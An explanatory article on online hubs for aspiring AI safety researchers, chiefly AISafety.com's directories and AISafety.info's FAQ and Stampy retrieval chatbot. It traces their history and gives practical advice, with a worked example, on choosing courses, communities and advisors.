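# Online resource hubs and link directories for aspiring AI safety researchers

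## What these sites are and how they came about

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. A resource hub is a website that gathers the courses, training programmes, organisations, communities, funders and job openings a person needs to join a field. The main example in AI safety is AISafety.com, a set of directories with a map of the field, which a small team launched in its present role in May 2024. AISafety.info, a separate site, explains the subject through a written FAQ and a chatbot. Much of the intended audience for both sites is newcomers, meaning people who want to work on AI safety but do not yet do so.

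### Why a newcomer needs a list

AI safety has no standard entry route comparable to medical school for aspiring doctors. Many small organisations run its courses, short programmes, grants and local groups, and each sets its own dates and chooses where to announce them. AI Safety Camp, for example, is a part-time online research programme, while ML4Good runs intensive in-person bootcamps. In 2025 Bryce Robertson, the project manager of AISafety.com, said there were more than 100 in-person AI safety communities around the world.

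News of all this spreads through newsletters, chat servers and two discussion sites: LessWrong, and the EA Forum of the effective altruism movement. Linsefors mentions in *Lots of Links*, a long page of links for the field, that many job openings appear in one channel of the AI Alignment Slack, a chat workspace. People who don't know about the workspace won't see them there. AI Safety Support, a small organisation that helped people at the start of their careers, published a list of programmes in January 2023. It asked for volunteers who could spend a few hours every week checking the places where announcements might appear, which every newcomer would have to do alone without a list.

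People have complained for years that AI safety resources are hard to find. In November 2020 AI Safety Support described the field's study guides and research agendas as "scattered around the internet". *AISafety.com*, the launch post for the site of that name, says people often reported trouble finding the right resources. In September 2026 an EA Forum user was still asking others where they point newcomers. The first two statements come from people who were building lists at the time and so had an interest in the claim, but the number of groups makes it easy to believe.

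### Six kinds of site

The sites differ in the question that a visitor brings to them.

- A directory is a maintained list of one kind of resource. Each entry, or listing, gives a link, a description and often a status, such as whether applications are open. The funders page of AISafety.com is a directory, and its visitor wants to know who gives money for this work and which of them might fund a particular project.
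- A field map is a visual directory that groups the field's organisations, programmes and projects by category. People open the one at AISafety.com to find out who works on what.
- An FAQ such as AISafety.info is for the person who wants to know what AI safety is, why anyone worries about it, and whether there is a reply to some objection.
- On a job board the question is who is hiring now. The best known in this field belongs to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.
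- A link list is one long page of links under headings. Linsefors recommends hers for looking up something specific. She advises beginners who feel overwhelmed to contact AI Safety Quest, a project that offers personal guidance, or else to look at the highlighted links and ignore the rest.
- A newsletter covers what is new since the last issue. Robertson (2024), in *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs*, planned four sections for his: new events, new training programmes, changes of date, and open calls.

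Real sites mix these. AISafety.com, for example, now has directories, a map, a selection of jobs and a newsletter, most of which started elsewhere.

### From a page of links to a hub

AI Safety Support had a web page from May 2020 and became an incorporated association in Australia that October. In its November 2020 announcement, it offered online discussion days, a mentoring scheme, a shared events calendar, and a page that tried to list every study guide and research agenda its author knew of. That page appears to be the first form of "Lots of Links". In *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources*, posted on the EA Forum in May 2023, Lizka knew of no more complete collection but regretted that readers could not add entries by commenting on it. Linsefors, who says she maintains the page "sporadically", last updated it on 13 December 2024. By then it linked to AISafety.com for further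 courses and upcoming events.

From late 2022, volunteers tried a different approach, building a small site for each kind of resource, each at its own address. Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a mostly volunteer group that makes websites and other tools for the field, built the first, aisafety.community, a directory of local and online groups. Its announcement is dated 28 October 2022 in LessWrong's *Collections and Resources*, an index of such posts.

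JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support announced the next site, aisafety.training, on the EA Forum on 17 January 2023 and on LessWrong four days later. His organisation had kept the list of programmes to use in its free career coaching calls. It made the list public so that people would rely less on word of mouth to hear of programmes, and provided a form for additions and an email address for corrections.

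*AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* (2023), posted on 6 April, introduced the third site, an illustrated map of research organisations, blogs, podcasts, training programmes, funders and more. Visitors could hover over an item for a short description and click it to open its website.

This way of working produced many web addresses. For a fundraiser, Alignment Ecosystem Development (2024) listed its own and its partners' projects, including eight whose addresses differed only in their endings: aisafety.world, .training, .community, .careers, .events, .quest, .info and .com. Two had not launched yet. AED said AISafety.com was being rebuilt to become the central hub. Søren Elverlin, the founder of a Danish AI safety group, had bought that domain in 2017, according to the site's *About us* page.

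The sites merged their newsletters first. On 3 May 2024 Robertson announced that those of aisafety.training and aisafety.events had become one, with a combined page at AISafety.com. The new AISafety.com followed on 17 May, and its makers accurately called it a "list-of-lists". *AISafety.com* credits AED for the communities list, map, projects and events, an older "Future Funding List" for the funders, 80,000 Hours for the jobs, and AISafety.info for the reading guide. One early commenter, who already knew many of the resources, thought they were fairly unlikely to use the site themselves but put the chance of sending it to someone else at 90%.

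Since then the team has alternated between adding pages and making the existing ones easier to use:

- On 4 March 2025 it announced a page of newsletters, books, podcasts and other media, in *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*.
- On 15 April 2025 Robertson announced the second version of the map in *Map of AI Safety v2*. It sorts the field into 16 categories and has its home at AISafety.com instead of at a domain of its own.
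- On 5 November 2025 came a redesigned homepage. In *New homepage for AI safety resources* Robertson conceded that the old one "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". The site had ten resource pages by then.
- On 19 April 2026 Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026), in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, introduced an eleventh page, for founders. The idea came from Ryan Kidd, who kept sending the same links to people who wanted to start an organisation.
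- On 5 August 2026 the team split events and training programmes into two pages and added a permanent list of programmes that recur, as Robertson reported in *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*.

The main change for visitors is that they can now find study groups, bootcamps and grants on three pages under one menu. In 2023 they would have had to visit at least two or three separate sites. The team moved the old lists to one address well before it rebuilt them. According to Robertson, the events page was little more than a set of tables embedded from Airtable, an online database service, until August 2026.

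### One site or many

The argument for merging is mostly about upkeep. Lists of courses, funders or local groups are easy to start but, as Robertson observes, they generally go out of date. His team collected them and made one group responsible for checking them, at first as news came in and later also through sweeps, which are scheduled checks of every listing in a directory. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Robertson's team took over the AI safety part of a wider database of effective altruism projects and still maintains it, while the rest of that database, to his knowledge, has no maintainer. "Lots of Links" still lists the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford under three headings, although the institute closed in April 2024, eight months before the page's last update.

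Both cases could equally be evidence for having a dedicated maintainer, though, and a separate site with one might do just as well. Merging also saves effort, since when Robertson hears of a new group he can add it to the map and the communities page in the same sitting.

The other advantage is having only one address to remember, but this has helped less than one might expect, because visitors can miss a page on a large site about as easily as they can miss a separate site. In interviews before the redesign, the team found that many regular users of AISafety.com knew only one or two of its ten pages, and often found the others useful once somebody showed them.

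Merging the sites could create a single point of failure. A few core members lead AISafety.com, and if they stopped, its lists of groups, events and funders would all start going out of date at once. This objection is sound but easy to overstate, because by 2024 AED was already maintaining all three of aisafety.world, aisafety.training and aisafety.community. Moving a site also leaves its old address in other people's lists. In September 2026, the Civic Tech Field Guide's entry *AI Existential Safety Map* (2024) still gave the map's address as aisafety.world and marked the project "Possibly Inactive", nearly a year and a half after the new version came out.

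The objection I would expect to matter more to a newcomer concerns editorial view.

AISafety.com's homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, describes the site's lists as "focused on preventing human extinction from AI", so readers concerned about, say, unfair automated decisions should expect to find little there. Compilers who share that focus still disagree. Linsefors puts a warning in capitals beside her link to the 80,000 Hours job board because it includes jobs at companies such as OpenAI that build ever more capable AI. She asks readers not to apply for these jobs, even when the title includes "safety". AISafety.com takes its jobs page from a filtered part of the same board. A newcomer who sees both sites learns that people in the field disagree about working at such companies, which a single site can easily leave out.

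Newcomers still find several starting points, and they would still have some if AISafety.com closed. The EA Forum's *AI safety resources and materials* index includes new lists from throughout 2026, among them a careers navigator in March, a "very long list" of hiring resources in May and a bulletin about funders in July.

### AISafety.com and AISafety.info

Newcomers can easily confuse AISafety.com and AISafety.info because their names and descriptions are so similar. Alignment Ecosystem Development calls AISafety.com a "central hub" and AISafety.info a "single-point-of-access". Longterm Wiki also labels its catalogue entry for AISafety.info, which is an FAQ, "AI Safety Resource Hub".

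AISafety.info answers questions about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It began as a project of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and his team writes the answers. The site had 280 answers at its soft launch in 2023, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. It is the better starting point for someone who wonders whether the danger is real or what "alignment" means. AISafety.com, which Elverlin and Robertson run with a different team, is more useful to someone who has settled those questions and wants a course, a local group or a grant.

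The teams are partners and link to each other's sites. The AISafety.com homepage has a box inviting visitors to learn what AI safety is at AISafety.info. The AISafety.info FAQ's answer to *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* opens with links to the AISafety.com directories for up-to-date programmes and application dates. The links come first because the FAQ's own short list can go out of date. In one stored copy of the site, the research programme MATS is still listed as "SERI MATS", a name it had dropped by May 2023.

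## Using a directory to choose the next step

Someone who follows those links to AISafety.com finds twelve pages with several hundred entries between them, and probably needs about four. The site works best for a visitor who arrives with a question and leaves with a few things to apply for. These steps get there with the least browsing:

1. Write the question down in one sentence. For most newcomers it is one of five: what to learn, where to meet people, who could mentor them, who would pay them, or who could advise them. "How do I get into AI safety?" is too broad to match any page.
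2. Open the page that fits. The self-study page is for learning, the communities and events pages are for meeting people, and the training page is for finding a mentor. Paid work is on the jobs page, and people who already have a project can try the funding page. Advisors have a page of their own.
3. Filter by time, level and deadline. Time usually rules out the most, since nobody who has to keep a job elsewhere can spend ten weeks on a fellowship in Berkeley.
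4. Cut the result to three to five options.
5. Open each option's own website and check the dates, hours, cost and entry requirements there.
6. Apply, then subscribe to a newsletter instead of coming back to browse.

Keeping several options is useful because most applications fail. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a LessWrong post, estimates that someone who applied to three to five projects in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a part-time online research programme, had about a 20% chance of getting in. For the summer 2026 round of MATS, which is full-time and paid, it estimates about 5%. Four applications at 20% each would give a 59% chance of at least one place if the decisions were independent. The real figure is lower because the same thin CV goes to all four. The upper limit of five is a rule of thumb, based more on the time it takes to check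 and fill in each application properly than on these odds.

### What each page shows

The pages vary a lot in detail, and the facts they leave out are often the ones a visitor needs to judge whether an option is realistic.

In a copy from 5 May 2026, *Self-study* has 24 courses and reading lists, each with a description, a category and the name of its maker. Only Google DeepMind's short course has a running time listed (75 minutes). A few descriptions indicate the level. Harvard's course is for graduate students, and the Center for AI Safety calls its machine learning course "PhD-level". For most of the others, readers have to open the syllabus to find out how many hours the material takes and how much mathematics it requires. Filtering for technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, still leaves 15 of the 24.

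*Communities* gives each group's platform, how active it is, and whether AI safety is its main focus. It lists groups ranging from the AI Alignment Slack to monthly study groups in Tokyo. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* announced an interactive map of the in-person groups, which sits above the searchable list. A listing can't show whether members answer newcomers' questions, so it helps to read a week of messages before judging a group. Some groups are invitation-only, including the Slack run by BlueDot Impact, which offers introductory courses.

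The funding page requires the most care. A preview copy of *Funding* from 2 May 2026 lists 65 funders, with each one's type and whether it is accepting applications. It shows 28 as open, but three of those had closing dates in February or March. Many of the others would not fund a newcomer, because they are venture capital firms, startup incubators, or programmes with grants of up to $5 million for research teams. The Long-Term Future Fund is a more plausible choice, as it funds individuals and small projects and takes applications all year. Most listings leave out how long a decision takes and what share of applicants get money.

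The map is more useful once a newcomer has a topic in mind. Its short descriptions don't include an organisation's size or whether it is hiring. A listing isn't a recommendation either. The map includes xAI and DeepSeek, two companies that build frontier AI models, under "capabilities research".

*Advisors* had 22 listings on 16 March 2026, three of them inactive. All offer free calls, and each listing describes whom the advisor helps. These descriptions matter more here than on the other pages because many advisors serve a narrow group, such as consultants, students choosing a thesis, or people who want to work in the British government. The page doesn't give waiting times, but it warns that 80,000 Hours turns some applicants down.

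*Media channels* lists more than 70 newsletters, podcasts, blogs, books and video channels, with a description and a format for each. Visitors who already know they want a podcast can filter by format. Most entries don't indicate how much reading a source involves, though the one for Zvi Mowshowitz's blog includes a warning that he posts "very often". One newsletter and one podcast are plenty for a newcomer with a job.

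*Volunteer projects* lists a contact person and a status for each project, but usually not the required hours. The contact is useful for someone who knows nobody in the field, especially since the monthly call where volunteers could hear about projects was on pause in March 2026. The status is important to check because anyone who volunteers for a project marked "Seeking owner" will be running it. A copy from April has some of these, including a proposal to translate key documents for readers in Germany, France, Japan and Korea.

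The jobs page gives each post's employer, location, skill set, minimum experience, role type and posting date, but not its salary or closing date. A preview copy of *Jobs* with posts up to 6 March 2026 also includes posts well outside AI safety, such as a fellowship in animal photojournalism and a procurement internship in Malawi, though the live page may filter those out. More usefully for newcomers, the copy includes several listings that aren't jobs, such as places on ARENA's London course in machine learning engineering for alignment work.

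The other two pages are for people who want to donate or build an organisation. *Donation guide* sorts its advice by the size of the gift and the time the donor can spend on the decision. It advises someone with $1,000 and less than an hour to give to a fund, and says someone with more time can look for projects directly. The version of 12 June 2025 refers donors to two platforms, GiveWiki and the Nonlinear Network, but by May 2026 the site's own funding page described GiveWiki as "no longer active" and dated the Nonlinear Network's last round to 2024.

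*Founder Toolkit* lists incubators, investors, articles and fiscal sponsors. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that handles money and paperwork for a project that has no legal entity of its own. Founders still have to ask what a sponsor charges and which countries it covers. Few newcomers need this page in their first year.

### Events, recurring programmes and the two newsletters

The events page and the training page now show the entry requirements and the cost or stipend. Both include dated listings, each for a particular conference or round of a course. Applications are often open for only a few weeks, so these listings soon stop being useful.

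The standing list of recurring programmes helps newcomers who have just missed a deadline. Suppose someone first hears of MATS on 8 June 2026, the day after applications for the autumn round closed. A list of open programmes would leave MATS out, even though it had also run a summer round and programmes like this usually come back. With a permanent entry, the newcomer can find the programme between rounds and have several months to learn the entry requirements and work towards them. A past round doesn't guarantee another, so the newcomer still has to get the next date from the programme itself.

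The weekly newsletter *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026) covers the dated listings. A typical entry gives a title, dates, a place, a deadline in bold and two or three sentences of description. The number of new training programmes varies a lot, with none in the issue of 29 May and twelve in the issue of 5 June. It helps to read each issue on the day it arrives, because some deadlines are very close. The 5 June issue announced a reading course that closed for enrolment on 7 June and an eight-week course in cooperative AI with a deadline of 12 June.

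The four issues from 21 May to 12 June 2026 list only new events and programmes, not the date changes and open calls that Robertson had planned to include. Subscribers might therefore never learn that a deadline has moved, and an entry they skim past may not be listed again.

The funding newsletter comes out about twice a month. It lists new opportunities and those about to close, so a reader who overlooked a grant the first time may get a reminder. The newsletter and the funding page use the same database, so a wrong date can appear in both.

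### A software engineer with ten hours a week

This example follows a hypothetical engineer in Europe on Friday 5 June 2026. The engineer writes software full-time, has never trained a neural network, has ten free hours a week and knows nobody in AI safety. The listings are real and come from that day's newsletter, the two issues before it, and copies of the other pages from March to May.

The engineer first asks, "How do I switch to AI safety?" A better question is "Would I be any good at the technical work, and would I like it?" Answering that depends mostly on learning, and almost as much on meeting people, so the self-study, training and communities pages are the most useful ones to open first. The jobs and funding pages can wait.

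The three newsletters announce fifteen training programmes. Three are about policy or governance. Six, including MATS, would take several weeks away from work, and five of those six also look for strong mathematicians. One is for security professionals. That leaves five:

- Superintelligence 101, an online course from Lens Academy that discusses the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in weekly sessions from 15 June to 27 July
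- ML4Good's technical bootcamp in southeast England, 2–10 September
- the same bootcamp in Lyon, 26 September to 4 October
- the course in cooperative AI, 6 July to 28 August
- a four-day summer school on alignment research in Prague, 13–16 July

Cooperative AI is a specialism, and it is early to choose one. The summer school would use up leave the engineer needs for a bootcamp, and its listing doesn't make clear how much participants should already know. So they keep the Lens course and the two bootcamps, and add ARENA's free online material from the self-study page, because machine learning is the skill they lack.

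The engineer should next check the details at the source, because published details can conflict. The newsletter says the bootcamp lasts eight days, *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* says seven, and the listed dates span nine. For someone with a job, the number of working days matters more than the total length. The English dates take up seven working days, while the Lyon dates take up only five because they run from a Saturday to a Sunday. Both have a deadline of 1 July. The engineer should also ask ML4Good about travel costs and ask Lens how many hours of reading go with each session.

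That weekend the engineer enrols with Lens, joins the AI Alignment Slack and requests calls with AI Safety Quest, Probably Good and 80,000 Hours. The next twelve weeks provide 120 hours:

| Dates in 2026 | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8–28 June | DeepMind's short course; a free online workshop on AI evaluations on 11 June; the first Lens sessions; the bootcamp application; any calls on offer; a start on ARENA | 30 |
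| 29 June – 2 August | ARENA exercises; the remaining Lens sessions | 50 |
| 3–30 August | One small project, with a public write-up | 40 |

This leaves perhaps 50 hours for ARENA. The in-person version takes about a month full-time, or roughly 160 hours, so the engineer will finish less than a third of the material. That should be enough to find out whether they enjoy the work. ARENA has its own Slack with study groups, and joining one makes it harder to give up after a few weeks.

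For the August project, BlueDot runs a 30-hour online sprint that takes participants through a short version of the research process. If no round fits, the engineer can work alone with the same 30-hour limit and spend the last ten hours writing up the result and asking for comments. A good alternative on the volunteer page is maintaining the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of writing on alignment that other tools draw on, which was looking for a maintainer in March. The role requires ordinary software skills and has a named contact, but it could easily take longer than a month.

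ML4Good says all backgrounds are welcome, and the roadmap post describes it as less demanding than the ARENA bootcamp. Some of the teaching may be familiar to someone who has spent a summer on ARENA exercises. I'd still apply, because eight days in a house with other people entering the field would be a better way to make contacts than posting on Slack.

By 30 August the engineer has a public piece of work, a few acquaintances and a fairly good idea of whether to continue. If the engineer wants to continue, a reasonable next step is to apply to a part-time programme such as SPAR, which doesn't require leaving the job. If the exercises were a chore, the engineer has found that out in 120 hours without having resigned.

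### How this goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably collecting links without acting on them. Saving a course for later feels like progress, and it is easy to do on the self-study page because nothing there has a deadline. A reader can check for this by counting applications, messages and booked calls. Someone who has thirty bookmarks and none of these after two weeks should choose one option and apply that evening.

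An option's position in a long list is a poor guide to whether it suits a particular reader. The order of the advisors page is partly a ranking, since the team uses visitors' reviews to help set it and puts inactive listings at the bottom. But the self-study list opens with collections of research essays from the AI Alignment Forum, followed by a guide to a highly theoretical approach to alignment. BlueDot's very short "Future of AI", recommended on the same page as an entry point for laypeople, comes tenth. A beginner who starts at the top and gives up may decide that the field is too hard, when the problem was the order of the list. It is better to go back to the question than to choose something only because it was near the top.

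In a copy from May 2026, the homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, features the AI Alignment Slack as the largest real-time community and a BlueDot course as the standard introduction. These are sensible defaults for someone who can't decide. But the self-study list from three days later has no course by the name used on the homepage, so a visitor would have to work out which of the four BlueDot courses on the list is the featured one.

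Deadlines in a directory can be too late or too early, so checking them on the programme's own page is still the right habit. Someone relying on the three expired entries on the funding page would have spent an evening preparing for a form that had already closed. A date that is too early does more harm, because the reader gives up on an opportunity that is still open and never finds out. A stored copy of AI Safety Training, the older site for programmes, carried a notice that exact dates could be wrong if volunteers had entered them before the official announcement, and referred readers to the programmes' own websites.

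The last mistake is to rely on a single page of the site, as some regular users do. A shortlist with only one kind of option may be a sign of this. For example, ARENA's teaching material is on the self-study page, but places on its eighth course appeared in the preview copy of the jobs page, as an entry-level listing. A reader who looked only at courses could have worked through the exercises alone without learning that they could apply to study in a classroom.

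### When to book a call instead

More browsing helps when the reader needs a fact that a website can supply, such as a date or a price. It doesn't help much when the reader can't complete the first step of stating a question, or is choosing between very different paths, such as a doctorate and a policy job. Those are good reasons to talk to someone, as are repeated rejections, since applicants can't learn from a directory what was wrong with their applications.

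In *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* (Robertson and Elverlin, 2025), Robertson says he has his current role largely thanks to a call with 80,000 Hours. This is one story from the people launching the advisors page, and we don't hear from people whose calls led nowhere. The argument for calls doesn't depend on his story, though, because 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* offers introductions to experts and hiring managers as well as a review of options, and the engineer with no contacts can't get an introduction from a list.

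Because 80,000 Hours doesn't accept everyone, it makes sense to seek advice elsewhere at the same time. Probably Good advises people at all career stages, and when a reader asked whether to choose it or 80,000 Hours, it recommended applying to both. AI Safety Quest offers a lighter option called Navigation Calls. Its notice recruiting volunteers, *Help Newcomers Find Their Path in AI Safety*, describes these as 30-minute video conversations with peer advisors. A volunteer may know less about hiring than a professional advisor but can still help someone narrow down their options.

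The call lasts only half an hour, so the caller should send the shortlist in advance, along with the number of hours they have each week and the one question they couldn't settle alone. For the engineer, that question might be whether to spend August on the dataset or on a research project.

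## Answering newcomers' questions with an FAQ and a chatbot

Many newcomers have questions about AI safety itself before they need an advisor, and AISafety.info answers them. Its team writes answers to common questions and runs a chatbot called Stampy. *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the team's 2023 appeal to donors on Manifund, presents the chatbot as a way to cover the "long tail" of uncommon questions.

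According to AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, the site's coverage of existential risk deals mainly with future AI systems that could outsmart people and act in ways their designers never intended. Visitors worried about deepfakes or about criminals using today's chatbots will need other sources.

### Writing and revising the answers

Some of the FAQ's questions come from the public. In 2023 the team hosted monthly threads where people could ask anything about AGI safety, however basic. It announced in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [July 2023]* (2023) that it would use the questions and answers for the FAQ. Visitors could also type a question into the site's search box and request an answer if none came up.

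An editor drafts each answer in Google Docs, and the website publishes the text from there, so people can contribute without knowing how to program. Every published answer has an edit button that opens its document, where any reader can suggest corrections in comments for the editors to work through. The document also has a list headed "Related", which supplies the follow-up questions that appear below the answer. A reader can start with a general question and keep opening narrower ones.

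Volunteers write some of the answers, and the team has also paid editors through Distillation Fellowships ("distillation" means rewriting research to be shorter and easier to follow). By the soft launch in 2023, the team had run two fellowships, in each of which a small group spent three months improving and adding answers. According to Manifund, five to ten people worked remotely under Steven Kaas, grants covered the cost, and Rob Miles was to oversee quality control. The team found some of its fellows through write-a-thons, short events where anyone could add to the FAQ. The third write-a-thon ran from 6 to 9 October 2023.

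The site had 280 live answers at its soft launch and hundreds more in draft. In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the team most wanted feedback on factual and logical errors and listed suggestions for new questions last, which suggests that it was more worried about the quality of its answers than their number.

The replies to that post show how hard it is to write for complete beginners. One non-expert got stuck on the first page at a sentence about AI systems becoming "increasingly capable", and asked what kind of systems it meant and what they were capable of. The team agreed that the section needed work but pointed out that filling every gap would make it too long for an overview. Another reader liked the content but found the navigation confusing, because each question they opened added to the clutter and they couldn't tell which question had led to which.

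The site has since changed in ways that should help with both problems. AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety*, a longer introduction, gets to examples quickly. In a copy from April 2025, it starts with the computers that beat the world's best players at chess and Go. The homepage also offers a clearer route. A copy from March 2026, stored by Longterm Wiki, has one link for people whose reaction is "Wait, AI will do what?" and another for people who want more arguments. It then lists four pages on separate claims, such as that AI may pursue goals, followed by the advanced sections. The homepage doesn't give a current number of answers, but the project was still active, with a visitor survey and invitations to write or donate.

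The introduction comes from people who think the danger is real. The team aims to represent all the major positions when AI safety researchers disagree, but this leaves out people who think the whole field is mistaken. To its credit, the team told donors that the project could do harm if views common in the AI safety community turned out to be wrong. Reading a few critics as well would help someone who is undecided.

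### How Stampy answers a question

Stampy grew out of a competition in which a LessWrong user offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could talk newcomers through common misunderstandings about alignment. Several teams built prototypes, including AlignmentSearch, by Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee. *Chatbot with Your Data* (2023) describes another, which its developer built in a couple of days using parts of an earlier system that could only answer by copying a few words from a text. After OpenAI gave programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023, the prototype could write full replies. Some of the teams later combined their work.

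The method is called retrieval-augmented generation. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, normally answers from patterns it learned in training, which stopped at some date and left no record of where each claim came from. With retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and then gives them to the model together with the question. *AI Safety Chatbot*, the post that launched the prototype, describes how Stampy does this:

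1. A program downloads papers, blog posts and other texts on alignment and stores them in a database, with details such as the title and author.
2. It cuts each text into passages of a fixed size.
3. It stores the passages in a second database that can search by meaning. To make this possible, a model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
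4. When a visitor asks a question, the system turns that into an embedding too and picks out the passages whose lists are closest to it.
5. It puts those passages into a prompt, with instructions on how to structure the answer and cite sources.
6. The language model writes an answer from the passages, with links to the texts they came from.

A common way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Searching this way is very useful for beginners, who often don't know the field's vocabulary. A search for "Couldn't we just switch it off?" can return a passage on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down, even if the question and the passage share no words.

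Readers of the prototype could hover over jargon to see a one-sentence, human-written definition. They could also choose between three levels of difficulty, for which the model received the same passages but different instructions. Below each generated answer, the prototype showed follow-up questions with human-written answers, on a darker background so that readers could tell them from the generated ones.

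In the prototype, the language model always wrote the first answer, even if the FAQ already had a good one. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, an internal review of visits from June to early August 2024, noted this for a question about instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources. The reviewer suggested matching typed questions to the existing answers. By March 2026, a development copy of AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* described a system that does this, giving visitors the human-written answer if there is one and a generated answer otherwise. This seems a clear improvement, since an editor has at least read the human-written version.

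### The errors that remain

Retrieval makes Stampy less likely to cite papers that don't exist, because its links come from texts already in its database. Without retrieval, a language model can invent a paper with a plausible title and real authors. The retrieved passages also help the model answer specialist questions that its training may have barely covered.

The model can still misread a passage or combine two passages into a claim that neither author made. Splitting texts into fixed-size passages can separate a statement from the sentence that qualifies it. If the database has nothing on the question, the search still returns the closest passages, however unrelated they are. The team warns in its own explanation that Stampy will "sometimes hallucinate/confabulate/make stuff up", and in March 2026 the homepage carried the warning "Stampy can be inaccurate. Always verify its sources."

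The 2024 review found that a few visitors got an error message or no reply, and that some references listed the authors twice. The reviewer traced almost all the strange answers to one bug that put the newest question in the summary of the earlier conversation. Affected replies often began "Based on the sources provided" when there were no sources. The reviewer had worked out a fix and thought Stampy's answers to sincere questions from outsiders were satisfactory. That is mildly reassuring, but it is one person's impression from a few weeks of recordings, many of them of developers testing the system, and it doesn't include a check of the answers against their citations.

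The choice of texts also matters. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the public version of the collection, includes research papers, course readings, blogs, videos, forum posts and the FAQ itself. LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, make up about 31% of one stored copy by file size. According to the dataset's description, the LessWrong posts give too much weight to "doom and existential risk", and developers should be careful about training models on the dataset. Stampy uses the texts for retrieval instead of training, but the imbalance can still affect its answers because it can only retrieve what is there.

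The collection may also be out of date. The launch post promised automatic updates, but a reader commented that the dataset hadn't been updated and that the chatbot lacked information about some of the sites on AISafety.com's map. In the stored copy, the newest data files were nine months old and a few hadn't changed in a year, though the database Stampy searches could be newer than these public files. Still, the dataset had an open call for a maintainer in March 2026, and I wouldn't rely on Stampy for anything recent.

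Readers can check a citation in a minute or two by opening the link beside the claim that matters most and looking for the passage that supports it. A working link proves only that the source exists. If the passage isn't there, dropping the claim is safer than assuming Stampy took it from another source.

### When a written answer goes out of date

Human-written answers have their own weakness, since somebody has to notice when the facts change. An explanation of instrumental convergence can stay correct for years, but a description of a training programme may be wrong by the next round.

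The FAQ's answer to *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* uses an old name for MATS, but the description beside it is a bigger problem. In a development copy from May 2026, the description begins with "Four weeks" of online reading and discussion, at about ten hours a week. It then lists a two-week research sprint with an established researcher and, if that goes well, eight weeks in Berkeley. This adds up to fourteen weeks, but someone skimming the list could easily take MATS for a short part-time course.

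The answer doesn't mention that MATS is now full-time and paid. A newcomer with a job might think they could do the first month in the evenings, or might rule out the programme because they couldn't afford three months without an income. The list also has only five entries.

The links to AISafety.com above the list make the outdated text less of a problem, since a reader who follows the first one doesn't need the old description of MATS. Links can also go out of date. The answer refers to a single list of events and training programmes, which AISafety.com has since split in two. But fixing one link after a reorganisation is much less work than rewriting five descriptions whenever a programme changes.

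It might be better to explain the main types of programme, which change slowly, and leave the names, dates and hours to the directory. Deleting the descriptions and keeping only the links would be simplest, but a beginner may not know that research camps and mentoring programmes exist.

The chatbot can also give readers the old text until somebody rewrites it. Stampy gives the human-written answer when it has one, so a visitor who asks about training programmes will probably get this same list.

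### Asking a general AI assistant instead

A newcomer in 2026 could instead ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. When these assistants search the web, they work much like Stampy, retrieving some text and then writing an answer from it. The main difference is that Stampy searches texts that people working on AI safety have chosen, rather than the open web.

In 2023, the specialised tool may have been better than general assistants. Lemoine and colleagues thought AlignmentSearch gave far better answers than ChatGPT did without a special prompt, and that it was at least as good as GPT-4 and Bing's search assistant. However, they were judging their own tool informally, and general assistants have since become much more capable, so I would give this comparison very little weight today.

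Assistants are best at fitting advice to a particular person. The engineer in the earlier example had to open several pages of AISafety.com and compare them by hand. An assistant can read those pages with all the engineer's constraints in mind and explain why one bootcamp needs fewer days of leave than another. It can also suggest a reading order, or explain an idea again with an example from software engineering. Stampy can do a little of this, and visitors in the 2024 recordings used it in Spanish and Chinese and seemed satisfied. But it draws on alignment literature, which helps little in choosing between two bootcamps.

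The chatbot still depends on people keeping its source pages correct. If its search finds the FAQ's old answer about training programmes, it may describe MATS as it used to be and cite that answer. A reader could follow the link, find the same description, and still be misinformed about the programme.

An assistant can easily catch some stale information, such as the three entries on AISafety.com's funding page whose listed dates had passed. It is much less likely to notice that a programme has quietly ended or a deadline has moved if nobody has updated the page. It also usually can't read invitation-only chat groups, where some of the field's opportunities first appear.

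A precise request helps with both the fit and the checking. The engineer might write:

> I'm a software engineer in Europe with a full-time job, ten free hours a week and no machine learning experience. Using AISafety.com and the programmes' own websites, find AI safety programmes that are part-time or take no more than seven working days. For each, give the deadline, the cost, a link to the programme's own page and the page's date if it has one. Mark anything you couldn't confirm.

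Without the last sentence, an assistant may guess at missing information. The results still need the same checks as a directory's listings.

I would start with AISafety.info's written answer for a question about the ideas, such as why an AI system might resist being switched off, and then ask an assistant about anything still unclear. The directory, or an assistant that can read it, is a better starting point for choosing a programme. Stampy is most useful when the FAQ doesn't cover a question about alignment research and the reader wants links to the original papers and posts.

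When the AISafety.com team redesigned the homepage in November 2025, it asked readers what they thought of adding its own chatbot, which would direct people to resources based on their goals, skills and location. The team doesn't seem to have built this yet. A May 2026 copy of the homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, still used boxes such as "Find a job" and "Speak to an advisor" to guide visitors.

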